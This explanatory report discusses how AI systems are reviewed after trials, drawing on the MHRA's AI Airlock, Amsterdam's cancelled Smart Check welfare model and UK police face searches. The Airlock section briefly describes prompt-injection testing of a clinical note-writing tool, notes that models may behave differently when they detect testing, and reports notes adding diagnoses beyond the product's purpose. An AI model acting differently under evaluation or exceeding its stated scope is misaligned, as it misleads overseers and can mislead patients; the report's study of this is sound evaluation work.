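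A decision-maker under pressure will also tend to favour whichever aim is measured most precisely. The council's director might know exactly what it costs to read 229 messages but have only a vague sense of how a blocked call for help affects a tenant. The council could correct this by requiring the director to hear from dialect speakers before deciding, and by agreeing beforehand on limits that savings can't override. It might rule, for example, that no filter may block a message that mentions gas, fire or flooding, whatever language the tenant uses.

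## The review after a trial and the monitoring that follows

Limits agreed before a trial protect people only if a post-trial review checks the results against those limits. The organisers shouldn't carry out the review alone, because they will often have spent a year on the project and want it to continue.

### From results to a decision

Suppose the clinic with the eye-screening system has finished a six-month trial on 6,000 patients. Under the trial plan, the system should miss no more than 9% of patients with the disease, overall or in any ethnic group. The plan also required an ophthalmologist to reread a random tenth of the photographs that the system cleared.

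The reviewers first compare the results with those limits. The system cleared 4,900 patients and correctly flagged 550 with the disease. The ophthalmologist reread 490 of the cleared photographs and found five missed cases, which suggests about 50 among all 4,900. The system would then have missed 50 of 600 patients with the disease, or 8.3%, just inside the limit. But five cases give only a very rough estimate. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 17%, so the clinic hasn't shown that the system meets its limit.

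Next, the reviewers break the errors down by group. Suppose three of the five missed patients belonged to a group that makes up a tenth of the clinic's patients. Three cases are too few to estimate the group's error rate reliably, but they are a good reason to reread the group's other cleared photographs, about 440 in all.

The reviewers also read the incident reports and complaints, looking for causes that don't show up in the averages. Patients whom the system wrongly cleared are unlikely to complain, because they don't know they are ill. The clinic could ask local eye hospitals whether any of these patients have since arrived with the disease. It should also count the people who dropped out and those whose photographs the system couldn't read, since neither group appears in the miss rate.

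Then the reviewers check whether staff used the safeguards as planned. If the ophthalmologist did 400 of the 490 rereads in the first two months and then ran short of time, the estimate of missed disease includes little evidence from the last four. Staff may also have done more than the plan required. If nurses referred anyone they were worried about, regardless of the system's output, the results reflect the nurses' extra care as well as the system's performance, and a busier clinic might get worse results.

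The clinic can now adopt the system, change it, extend the trial or stop. Here an extension makes sense, because the result is unresolved. The extension needs a fixed end date and the original limits, or the organisers could keep going until they got a good month by chance. If the clinic changes the threshold instead, it has to test the new setting on new patients. Stopping is also a realistic option. Amsterdam cancelled its welfare fraud model after a pilot.

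### Criteria chosen after the results

Suppose the clinic had set no limit beforehand. After seeing an estimate of 8.3%, its managers might sincerely conclude that 10% was a reasonable limit. If the estimate had been 11%, they might have settled on 12%. Passing a limit set this way is weak evidence, because a worse system would have passed too.

The choice of measure creates the same problem. Suppose the clinic compares the system with an ophthalmologist on 20 independent measures, and the two are equally good on all of them. At the usual 5% significance level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one comparison will significantly favour the system. If the clinic reports only that one, readers can't tell luck from a real advantage.

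Reviewers should still consider some findings that the plan didn't mention, such as the software attaching a few results to the wrong patients. They can wait for another trial to confirm an unexpected benefit, but an unexpected harm can justify an immediate pause, because carrying on would expose more patients while somebody investigates.

### The AI Airlock

Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock. Developers test AI medical devices there alongside regulators and other experts, mainly to find out where the rules are unclear. The sandbox doesn't decide whether a hospital should adopt a product, so it is more useful as evidence about the methods of a post-trial review than as an example of a complete one.

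About 40 developers applied to the pilot, which ended in March 2025, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The regulator accepted five, and four finished after one became insolvent. Applicants needed a product that was ready to test, so they were probably better prepared than most developers.

Three of the four projects mainly concerned testing before use. Philips generated 4,000 artificial radiology reports and had a language model judge their quality, which raised the worry that one model would repeat another's mistakes. OncoFlow compared ways of explaining an AI system's advice on cancer treatment. AutoMedica's tool answers medical questions by looking up official guidelines. It invented nothing in its answers to 436 questions, while a baseline model invented information 23 times. This is a clear improvement, but a test of that size can't rule out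 an error rate as high as one in 145. The MHRA recommends monitoring after launch partly because such errors may be too rare to appear in earlier tests. The fourth developer, Newton's Tree, tested a monitoring dashboard in two hospitals.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and took seven candidates from 51 applicants. Three candidates tested their products on data, and the other four only discussed theirs at expert workshops. None of the tests affected patients' care. The candidates themselves ran the tests and wrote up the results in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026).

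### Where controlled tests fell short

One candidate, TORTUS, makes software that transcribes medical consultations and uses a language model to write the clinical notes. The company tested two safeguards. A checker compares each statement in a note with what the clinician and patient said, and removes or rewrites unsupported ones. A filter screens any extra text the clinician types to block instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request for a diagnosis.

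In the simulated consultations, TORTUS added text designed to change the software's behaviour, and the filter significantly reduced the resulting errors. In real consultations, which the company processed in the background, the filter had no significant effect, probably because clinicians rarely try to misuse the software. The checker worked in both settings. If TORTUS had relied on the simulation, it would have overestimated the filter's benefit to ordinary patients, although the filter may still be worth keeping to guard against rare deliberate misuse.

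Language models may also behave differently if they can detect that they are being tested, so good test results may overstate how well they behave in ordinary use.

NHS England found a different weakness in its monitoring while testing a tool that drafts summaries of hospital stays. A second language model scored the summaries. The team created four weeks of artificial patient notes and introduced an unfamiliar disease halfway through, but the scores didn't change.

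The summariser may have inferred what it needed from the symptoms in the notes, which would be good news. But the scoring model also lacked information about the disease, so it could have missed the same mistakes. The scores fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other clues. NHS England concluded that it would be more effective to watch for unexpected inputs and get rapid feedback from users.

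The same team replaced the tool's underlying model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team had decided beforehand that no measure should become significantly worse. The new summaries were more complete and concise but less readable, so on a strict reading the new model failed. Without that criterion, the team could easily have reported two improvements and a minor trade-off. The scores were not very reliable, however. The completeness score varied widely when the team ran the same notes through the whole process 500 times.

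### Systems that exceed their stated purpose

TORTUS's software is for writing notes, and its stated purpose excludes diagnosis and treatment decisions. Without the safeguards, 39% of real notes contained at least one unsupported statement that could influence a clinical decision. The figure was 20% with both safeguards on and 17% with the checker alone. TORTUS calls this "drift", but it measured departure from the product's purpose rather than change over time.

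Another language model flagged the statements, using a broad definition. One flagged statement recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician hadn't given. In the simulated notes, with both safeguards on, 0.3% had a flagged statement about a diagnosis and 1% had one about a prescription. Those shares are small, but 1% of 10,000 notes is still 100 patients. TORTUS also certifies its own product, which UK rules allow for the lowest-risk class of medical device, so no outside body has to check whether its monitoring is adequate.

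A product's purpose can also change as its developer adds features. Numan, a digital healthcare company, offers an AI health coach to people on its weight-loss programme. Workshop participants thought general advice about diet and exercise was clearly not medical. They were less sure about a coach that explained a person's own blood tests or remembered their symptoms over time.

The MHRA notes that features that are individually low-risk can together make something that looks like a medical device. Participants took disclaimers seriously when they discussed products in the abstract, but when given concrete examples, they judged mostly by what the product did. Reviewers should therefore look at what users can do with the whole product, because they could miss the combined effect of new features if they approve each one separately.

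### Staff who check less over time

Many AI systems rely on a person to catch their mistakes. The MHRA warns that users may check less carefully as they get used to accurate results. This is plausible, but nobody measured it in the second phase, where workshop participants only said they expected it. NHS England had planned to test for over-reliance, but it had no established users and ran out of time.

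The pilot provides somewhat better evidence. The dashboard from Newton's Tree tracked the quality of chest X-rays, the AI's outputs and how often staff agreed with the AI. Agreement stayed fairly stable in Leeds but rose over time in Glasgow. Readers in Glasgow also reported more positive findings as the study went on, a statistically significant difference from Leeds.

Each site had only four readers. The Glasgow readers were all trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. Three of the four in Leeds had more than ten years' experience, and they worked ordinary hours. The study therefore can't separate inexperience from tiredness, and a single reader could account for much of the trend.

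The MHRA says in its summary that the pilot "identified a pattern of over-reliance", but in its account of the project it says only that the results may suggest one. The cautious version is more accurate, because the analysis was unfinished and trainees might agree with an AI system more often as they get better at reading X-rays.

NHS England proposes tracking how much clinicians edit each draft summary. This is easy to do, but a fall in editing could mean either that clinicians have stopped checking or that the drafts have improved. A hospital could find out which by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many clinicians catch, as long as somebody removes the rest before they reach a patient's record. Suppose clinicians catch 40 of 50 planted errors in the first month and 25 of 50 six months later. Even if the software's error rate stays at 1%, the proportion of statements in patients'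 records that are wrong would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%.

### What the evaluations measured

Neither independent evaluation of the Airlock reports whether patients benefited. The University of Nottingham evaluated the pilot by observing meetings and interviewing 25 people in 29 sessions about their experience and how the programme worked. Woodnewton, a research agency, evaluated the second phase through interviews, surveys and observation. It found that participants were very satisfied and had learned a lot, and that their most consistent request was for clearer guidance from the regulator. Technical experts thought the testing should last six to twelve months.

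Woodnewton's published findings include no results on patients' health or on how errors differed between groups. That is understandable for a programme meant to improve regulation, but it means satisfaction with the Airlock is not evidence that the products in it are safe or fair.

### Which changes matter to patients

Statistical tests can detect unimportant changes and miss important ones. The MHRA found this distinction between detectability and importance in all three areas that the second phase studied. A national eye-screening service with about 94,000 confirmed cases would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed disease from 5% to 5.2%. That is two more missed patients in every 1,000 with the disease, which may or may not justify changing the system. The rise would be more serious if the extra patients all had the form of the disease most likely to blind them.

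A single clinic has the opposite problem. Suppose its system used to miss 5% of cases in one ethnic group and now misses 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of confirmed cases it needs in that group is:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} + 0.842\sqrt{0.08 \times 0.92}\right)^2}{0.03^2} \approx 480$$

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test, and 0.03 is the size of the rise. If the group makes up a tenth of all cases, the clinic needs about 4,800 cases overall. At 600 cases every six months, that would take four years. By then the system would have missed about 38 people in the group instead of 24.

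Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the original 5% as exactly known. If the clinic has to estimate that figure from an earlier period, it needs about 1,060 cases in the group from each period. The confirmed cases also have to include people the system missed, so somebody must keep checking patients it cleared. For some diseases, no check is good enough. Eye2Gene, another Airlock candidate, predicts which gene is causing an inherited eye disease, but genetic tests are inconclusive for more than 40% of these patients.

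Testing more often doesn't solve the problem. If the clinic runs a separate test on each month's results at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. Results from small samples also vary a lot by chance. Participants at one Airlock workshop discussed Octopath, which looks for signs of cancer in tissue samples. It detected about 91% of true cases, but the figure varied noticeably from week to week, which the case study attributes to changes in the patient population. That may be right, but with 50 true cases a week, chance alone could easily move the figure between 83% and 99%.

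Clinics that use the same system could pool their results, which would reveal a problem in a small group much sooner. They could also set tiered limits, as the MHRA suggests. Crossing a lower limit would lead to extra checks, such as rereading more photographs from the affected group, and only crossing a higher one would pause the system. Clinicians should help choose the limits, because a statistician can calculate how quickly the clinic would notice 14 extra missed patients but can't decide whether missing that many is tolerable.

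Each limit also needs a named person who must respond when the system crosses it. Participants in the pilot's workshops warned that a dashboard could flag a problem and nobody would act, because the manufacturer and the hospital would each think it was the other's job.

### When to review the system again

Some changes should trigger a fresh review even if the monitoring looks normal.

| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to check |
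|---|---|---|
| Retraining or a new underlying model | A better average can hide worse results for one group | Errors by group, on new cases |
| A new population, site or type of equipment | The system may make different errors there | A local test before staff rely on it |
| A new purpose or feature | People may use it for decisions that nobody has reviewed | The whole pre-trial review |
| Less human checking | More of the system's errors reach patients | How many planted errors staff catch |
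| A crossed limit or serious incident | The system may already be causing harm | Recent cases, starting with the worst-affected group |
| Many small updates | Together they may amount to a different system | The current version against the one in the trial |

A new site can differ more than its managers expect. In the pilot, X-rays from Glasgow had twice as many artefacts, such as jewellery, as X-rays from Leeds.

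The technical size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. DeepX, which makes a system for assessing possible skin cancers, considered gradually reducing how often clinicians confirm the system's results. That would remove a safeguard, even though the model itself might not change. In NHS England's tests, adding a few sentences that told a model to write as a senior consultant made its summaries measurably more complete. DeepX also wanted to know whether it could retrain its model if monitoring showed worse results for some skin tones. It should be able to, but it would have to retest the model on every group, because a change that improves results for one group can worsen them for another.

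Reviewing every update in full would be slow and could delay a correction that patients need. A developer can instead agree a "predetermined change control plan" with the body that certifies its product. The plan lists the changes the developer may make, the limits on them and how the developer will check each one. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* warns that a change's effects may become apparent only after a period of real use, so the checks have to continue after the update. In March 2026, members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the MHRA, agreed on the need to consider how to build monitoring into these plans (*Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission*, 2026).

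Draft UK regulations published in 2026 provide for such plans, but not for devices in the lowest-risk class. TORTUS's software is in that class, and NHS England intends to put its summariser there too. Hospitals that use these products could write similar rules into their contracts, requiring the supplier to announce every update and to test the current version once a year against the one used in the original trial.

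## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, from first review to cancellation

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for staff to investigate. Over the next four years the city carried out impact assessments, consulted experts and welfare recipients, tested the model for bias, corrected it and tried it on real applicants. It cancelled the project in November 2023. Outsiders know a lot about the project because the city gave journalists the model and ran the journalists' tests on data it could not legally share. The main analysis is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that had already exposed biased welfare models elsewhere.

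### What the city wanted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications and can send suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by the same newsroom and two news outlets.

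Smart Check was meant to eventually replace the caseworker's first selection. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of them, and select them with less bias than its caseworkers did. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes keeping people out of debt as the main aim, since applicants who receive too much have to repay the excess.

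Officials knew that a fraud model could do serious harm. An algorithm had contributed to a national scandal in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam had also once used a scorecard that treated gender, parenthood and neighbourhood as risk factors.

The new model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, so staff could see how many points each input added to a score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

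Smart Check could flag an application for investigation, but it did not decide the claim. According to *Researchworthiness*, its public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. These checks could prevent a wrongful rejection, but an honest applicant would still be investigated if the first employee agreed with the model.

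### The recipients' objection

The city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It did not get approval from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups.

City staff presented the model to the council in autumn 2021 and answered questions. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. According to the City of Amsterdam, the council's members had three objections. They considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a risk factor. They thought processing so much personal data to find irregularities was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected to the city using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

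The developers removed age and several other inputs, which answered part of the first objection. Removing inputs could not answer the second, because the council thought it was wrong to score every applicant to find the 3%, and even an unbiased model would have done that.

The elected city council could have decided whether Smart Check was proportionate, but its members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot, and nobody asked them to vote on it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. He may have been right about how they would have voted, but that doesn't answer the argument about proportionality.

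### Why the city chose false positive share

Amsterdam's main fairness metric was the false positive share, the percentage of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city's general guide for staff who build models, recommends choosing a metric by first asking what harm a system could do and to whom. For Smart Check, the harm was an undeserved and intrusive investigation, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups.

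The city rejected the false discovery rate, the percentage of flags that are wrong, as too concerned with the model's efficiency. That objection seems a little unfair, because anyone under investigation also has an interest in flags being reliable. But the false positive share was easier to calculate. The city only had to investigate the people the model flagged and count how many of those wrongly flagged belonged to each group. Calculating a false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people the model didn't flag had correct applications.

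The choice had a large effect on how biased the first model looked. Lighthouse Reports published these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Metric | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.0% | 34.6% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% | Dutch |

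The model flagged over half of non-Dutch applicants, and honest non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as honest Dutch ones. Flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, however, so applicants from either group could object to the model.

The false positive share made the first complaint look milder than it was. It showed non-Dutch people as only 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The measures differ because the share divides wrongful flags by the whole group, including people whose applications did need investigating. The published figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigating, so a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.7% to match the Dutch one, its metric would have shown equality, but non-Dutch applicants who didn't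 need investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts.

Those base rates also show that this data looked nothing like the ordinary flow of applications, of which caseworkers flagged only about 7%.

### The test without consequences

The city first tried the model in May 2022 on applications received between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications the model flagged to find out which flags were right. The results had no effect on the applicants, so the trial could expose a bad model before it hurt anyone.

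The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch applicants. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Neither nationality nor sex was an input to the model, so other inputs must have been correlated with them.

The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The city could therefore compare the two fairly, but the comparison was difficult because replacing caseworkers with this model would have shifted the burden of wrong flags from some groups to others.

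### Reweighting the data

Smart Check had learned from 3,400 past investigations. If investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Western applicants, the model would have learned to repeat their mistakes. The city tried to correct for this by changing how much each past case counted in training.

Suppose investigators had found a problem in 60 of 100 past cases in one group and 45 of 100 in another, or 52.5% overall. Without changing any records, the developers can count each problem case in the first group as 0.875 of a case and each clean one as about 1.19. In the second group, they can count each problem case as about 1.17 and each clean one as about 0.86. Both groups then have a weighted problem rate of 52.5%, so inputs that mainly separate the two groups are less useful to the model for predicting problems.

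Amsterdam did this for Western and non-Western nationality, and the gap in false positive share almost disappeared. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning saw the result as permission to continue.

The city did not try to correct the bias against men, which remained. It also had not checked how the model treated parents. Lighthouse Reports later found that the first model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that they fared even worse after the reweighting.

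Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its AI systems, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Each smaller group would be harder to check. The journalists' reanalysis compared people by one characteristic at a time, so it couldn't rule this out either.

### The live pilot

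Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the City of Amsterdam says it began in April. The model scored nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time investigators could act on the ones it flagged.

| Selection method | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, on past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
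| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The biases by nationality and sex had both reversed. The model's basic purpose was to reduce the number of investigations, but it increased them, and they were about as likely to find a problem as those chosen by caseworkers.

The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account of the same pilot. In its final evaluation, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings that the model flagged more people and its flags were no more reliable, which together imply that it wrongly flagged more people. The journalists' account deserves more weight because they published the counts behind it.

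In early November de Zwart advised the city to end the project, arguing that it risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was necessary enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that the pilot would stop. The council endorsed the decision the following April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, but the city had stopped using the model long before then.

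Amsterdam's public Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate. It does not explain why the city gave the system up.

### Why the results changed

Investigations rose because the model was trained on cases that were more likely to have problems than those in the pilot. Caseworkers had already picked out the training cases as suspicious, and investigators had found a problem in more than half of them. The pilot covered every new application, and most of those had no problem.

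A score from such a model means something different on the wider population. Suppose half the training cases were problems, but only 7% of new applications were, and nothing else had changed. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27. Adjusting for the lower base rate gives:

$$1.27 \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096$$

Odds of 0.096 are a probability of about 9%. An applicant just above the threshold would have had about that chance of having a faulty application, although the model seemed to rate it as more likely than not. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have meant fewer investigations, but the city would have had to test the groups again, because a gap between them can widen or shrink when the threshold moves.

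The threshold doesn't obviously explain why the biases reversed. The developers had reweighted by nationality, so overcorrection may explain why that bias reversed. But the bias by sex also reversed, even though they had not reweighted by sex.

Chance could account for some of the gap. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. If the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in six. The higher the error rates, the stronger the evidence the same relative gap would provide. De Koning's summary, that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, fits a pilot of this size, but Groot Wassink's later description of a pilot that showed "enormous bias" is harder to defend.

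The labels may also have shifted. The city admitted that its staff's labels of "investigation-worthy" were open to subjective interpretation, so a false positive is only a flag that a particular investigator considered unnecessary. In the pilot, these fell more often on women and Dutch nationals, just as they had when caseworkers did the selecting. Investigators may have been readier to clear people in these groups, however they had been selected. This is a guess, but it would explain why two very different methods of selection produced the same pattern. The city could have tested it by having two investigators judge the same files independently.

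Or the applicants may have changed between the pandemic and the pilot in the summer of 2023, and a few months is a short period to judge from. Running the first model on the pilot's applications would help separate such a change from the effect of reweighting. If it now wrongly flagged women and Dutch people too, the population or the labels had probably changed. This test would still be incomplete, because investigators never examined many of the people whom only the first model would have flagged.

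The pilot's design made all these explanations harder to tell apart. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city had no manual selection to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications, but this may be the employee who checked the model's flags, and that check wouldn't show whom caseworkers would have chosen by themselves. If caseworkers had separately marked the same 1,600 applications, the city would have known whether they too were wrongly flagging more women that summer.

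The city also had trouble reproducing its own work when it reran parts of the analysis for the journalists. It couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding. The new results supported the same conclusions, and these problems don't undermine the main findings. Still, the city would have partly failed a basic test of transparency for reviewers, despite having a readable model, a public register entry and several impact assessments.

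### Whether fairness is a game of whack-a-mole

Reweighting Amsterdam's model narrowed the gap in false positive rates but widened the gap in false discovery rates. Lighthouse Reports presents this kind of trade-off as a mathematical certainty, saying that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. That general claim is wrong. The conflict between metrics rules out perfect equality on every metric at once, but a better model can still narrow several gaps together.

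The first model's figures can show this. Per 1,000 people in each group, it correctly flagged 354 non-Dutch and 209 Dutch applicants, and wrongly flagged 177 non-Dutch and 137 Dutch applicants. Suppose a better model correctly flagged 354 non-Dutch and 278 Dutch applicants, and wrongly flagged 118 and 103, with the base rates unchanged at 60% and 47%.

| Metric | First model: non-Dutch | Dutch | Better model: non-Dutch | Dutch |
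|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.0% | 34.6% | 47.2% | 38.1% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% | 29.3% | 19.4% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% | 25.0% | 27.0% |

To shrink every gap, whether measured in percentage points or as a ratio, and wrongly flag fewer people in both groups, a model would need better information about which applications contain mistakes. Reweighting can't supply that information because it only changes how much the city's existing cases count, so trade-offs are much more likely.

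Other cities can't conclude from Smart Check that every improvement must cause an equal harm elsewhere, which would make it pointless to collect better data or clearer labels. Amsterdam had neither, so its results don't show whether they would help.

### Did the process work?

One reading is that Amsterdam's process worked. The test on past applications revealed a serious bias before it could harm anyone. The pilot was small, the city measured the right things, and when the results were bad, a politician with the authority to stop the project did so. Many organisations would have adjusted the threshold, reported the most flattering metric and carried on. De Koning had wanted the city to find out whether the model worked rather than assume it did.

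Some people who built or study such systems think the city was too strict. De Koning would have liked about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. They have a point about the alderman's condition that the city be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No trial of 1,600 applications could provide that certainty, and the caseworkers would not have met the condition either.

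The other reading is that the process failed, because years of careful review never settled whether the system should exist. De Zwart thought the city had used every tool that responsible AI recommends and had still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Elisabeth IJmker, a Green city councillor, worried that all the protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling residents is justified at all. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council had distrusted the project from the start, even though she thought the existing system, which relied on caseworkers, was discriminatory.

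The first reading is correct that evidence changed the decision, and this is better evidence of a working review than any completed form. But the city stopped because of the model's results. If the pilot had shown equal error rates and fewer investigations, Smart Check would probably have continued, even though the Participation Council's objection about proportionality would have been just as strong. The elected council didn't need a pilot to answer that objection. It could have debated it in the spring of 2022, when the recipients sent their advice, and either publicly accepted the purpose or ended the project more than a year earlier.

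An earlier debate might also have brought up alternatives. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's contract. IJmker wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A mistaken flag would then presumably lead to an unnecessary offer of help.

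After the cancellation, caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate. In a 2024 draft letter to the council (City of Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*), Groot Wassink proposed a pilot that would add random checks to those based on suspicion, to find out whether bias affects whom staff select. Random checks would also show how often applications that raised no suspicion contain mistakes, which Smart Check's training data could not show. But if the Participation Council's 3% is about right, about 97 of every 100 people chosen at random would be checked for fraud they hadn't committed. The city also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

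## What happens when a review finds bias: police face searches in the UK

Amsterdam gave up its model after a bad trial. British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their national face search tool was biased. They raised the tool's threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed that decision the following month. The public did not learn any of this until December 2025.

The tool is part of the Police National Database, which the Home Office provides together with the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), the body that coordinates policy between forces. The Home Office says forces run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody images.

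### A higher threshold for one month

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reconstructed much of the story from NPCC documents. The Home Office updated the search software in 2021. Its tests in 2022 found that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches, but that false positives were more common among women and performance varied between racial groups. In winter 2023 the Home Office and the police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software properly, alongside work to greatly increase the number of searches.

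In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the laboratory had found more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The NPCC ordered forces to raise the threshold enough to reduce the bias significantly. Forces then complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC withdrew the order. According to its documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%.

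| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Home Office tests find more false positives among women |
| Autumn 2024 | The NPCC raises the threshold, then reverses the order a month later |
| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the laboratory's report and opens a consultation on new laws |
| Mid-December 2025 | Journalists reveal the reversal |
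| November 2026 | The government proposes a watchdog, and police inspectors report |

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. The Home Office did disclose that, at the police's setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software achieved this at a threshold of 0.8, but at 0.85 it missed about 3% of Black and white volunteers. The police setting was therefore probably 0.8 or lower. At 0.8, the software falsely matched nearly 10% of the pictures of Black women. The Home Office said the bias occurred "in a limited set of circumstances".

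### The case for the lower threshold

Police treat a match as a lead rather than evidence. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for supporting evidence before acting on it. If these checks work, a false match takes up a few minutes of staff time, while missing a true match could leave a rape or murder unsolved. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. After the laboratory's findings, the police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine the matter.

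This is a reasonable argument for tolerating some false matches, but a weaker answer to the complaint about bias, because checking can make false matches rarer without making them more equal between groups. Suppose staff reject 95% of false matches in every group. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of searches that send a detective after the wrong person would fall from 5.5% to 0.28% for pictures of Black people and from 0.04% to 0.002% for pictures of white people, leaving the ratio between the groups unchanged.

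The argument also depends on how well staff check possible matches in practice. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, HMICFRS found in November 2026 that officers had in some cases relied too heavily on possible matches without making enough other checks. Police also didn't always record their use of the tool, so somebody could become a suspect without any record of why. "Some cases" could mean very few. But the poor records also make it less reassuring that no wrongful arrests have been reported, since a force can't report a mistake it can't trace. No one knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match.

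### What the 14% leaves out

When the threshold went up, 42 of every 100 searches stopped returning a face, three-quarters of those that had previously returned one. The figures don't show how many useful leads police lost, because they count every search that returned a face, whether or not it was the right person.

The laboratory's results allow a rough estimate of how many of the lost matches were correct. Suppose the NPCC chose a threshold of 0.9. On the test photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 cut correct matches from about 99% to 92% and eliminated false ones. If the same held for police searches, all 14 remaining matches would be correct, compared with about 15 correct matches before the change. Only about one of the 42 lost matches would have been the right person.

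For this to be true, nearly half of the searches for people who weren't in the database must have returned a stranger. The laboratory's false positive rates were far lower, but it searched only 180,000 images. The police search about 100 times as many, which gives the software many more strangers to confuse with a suspect.

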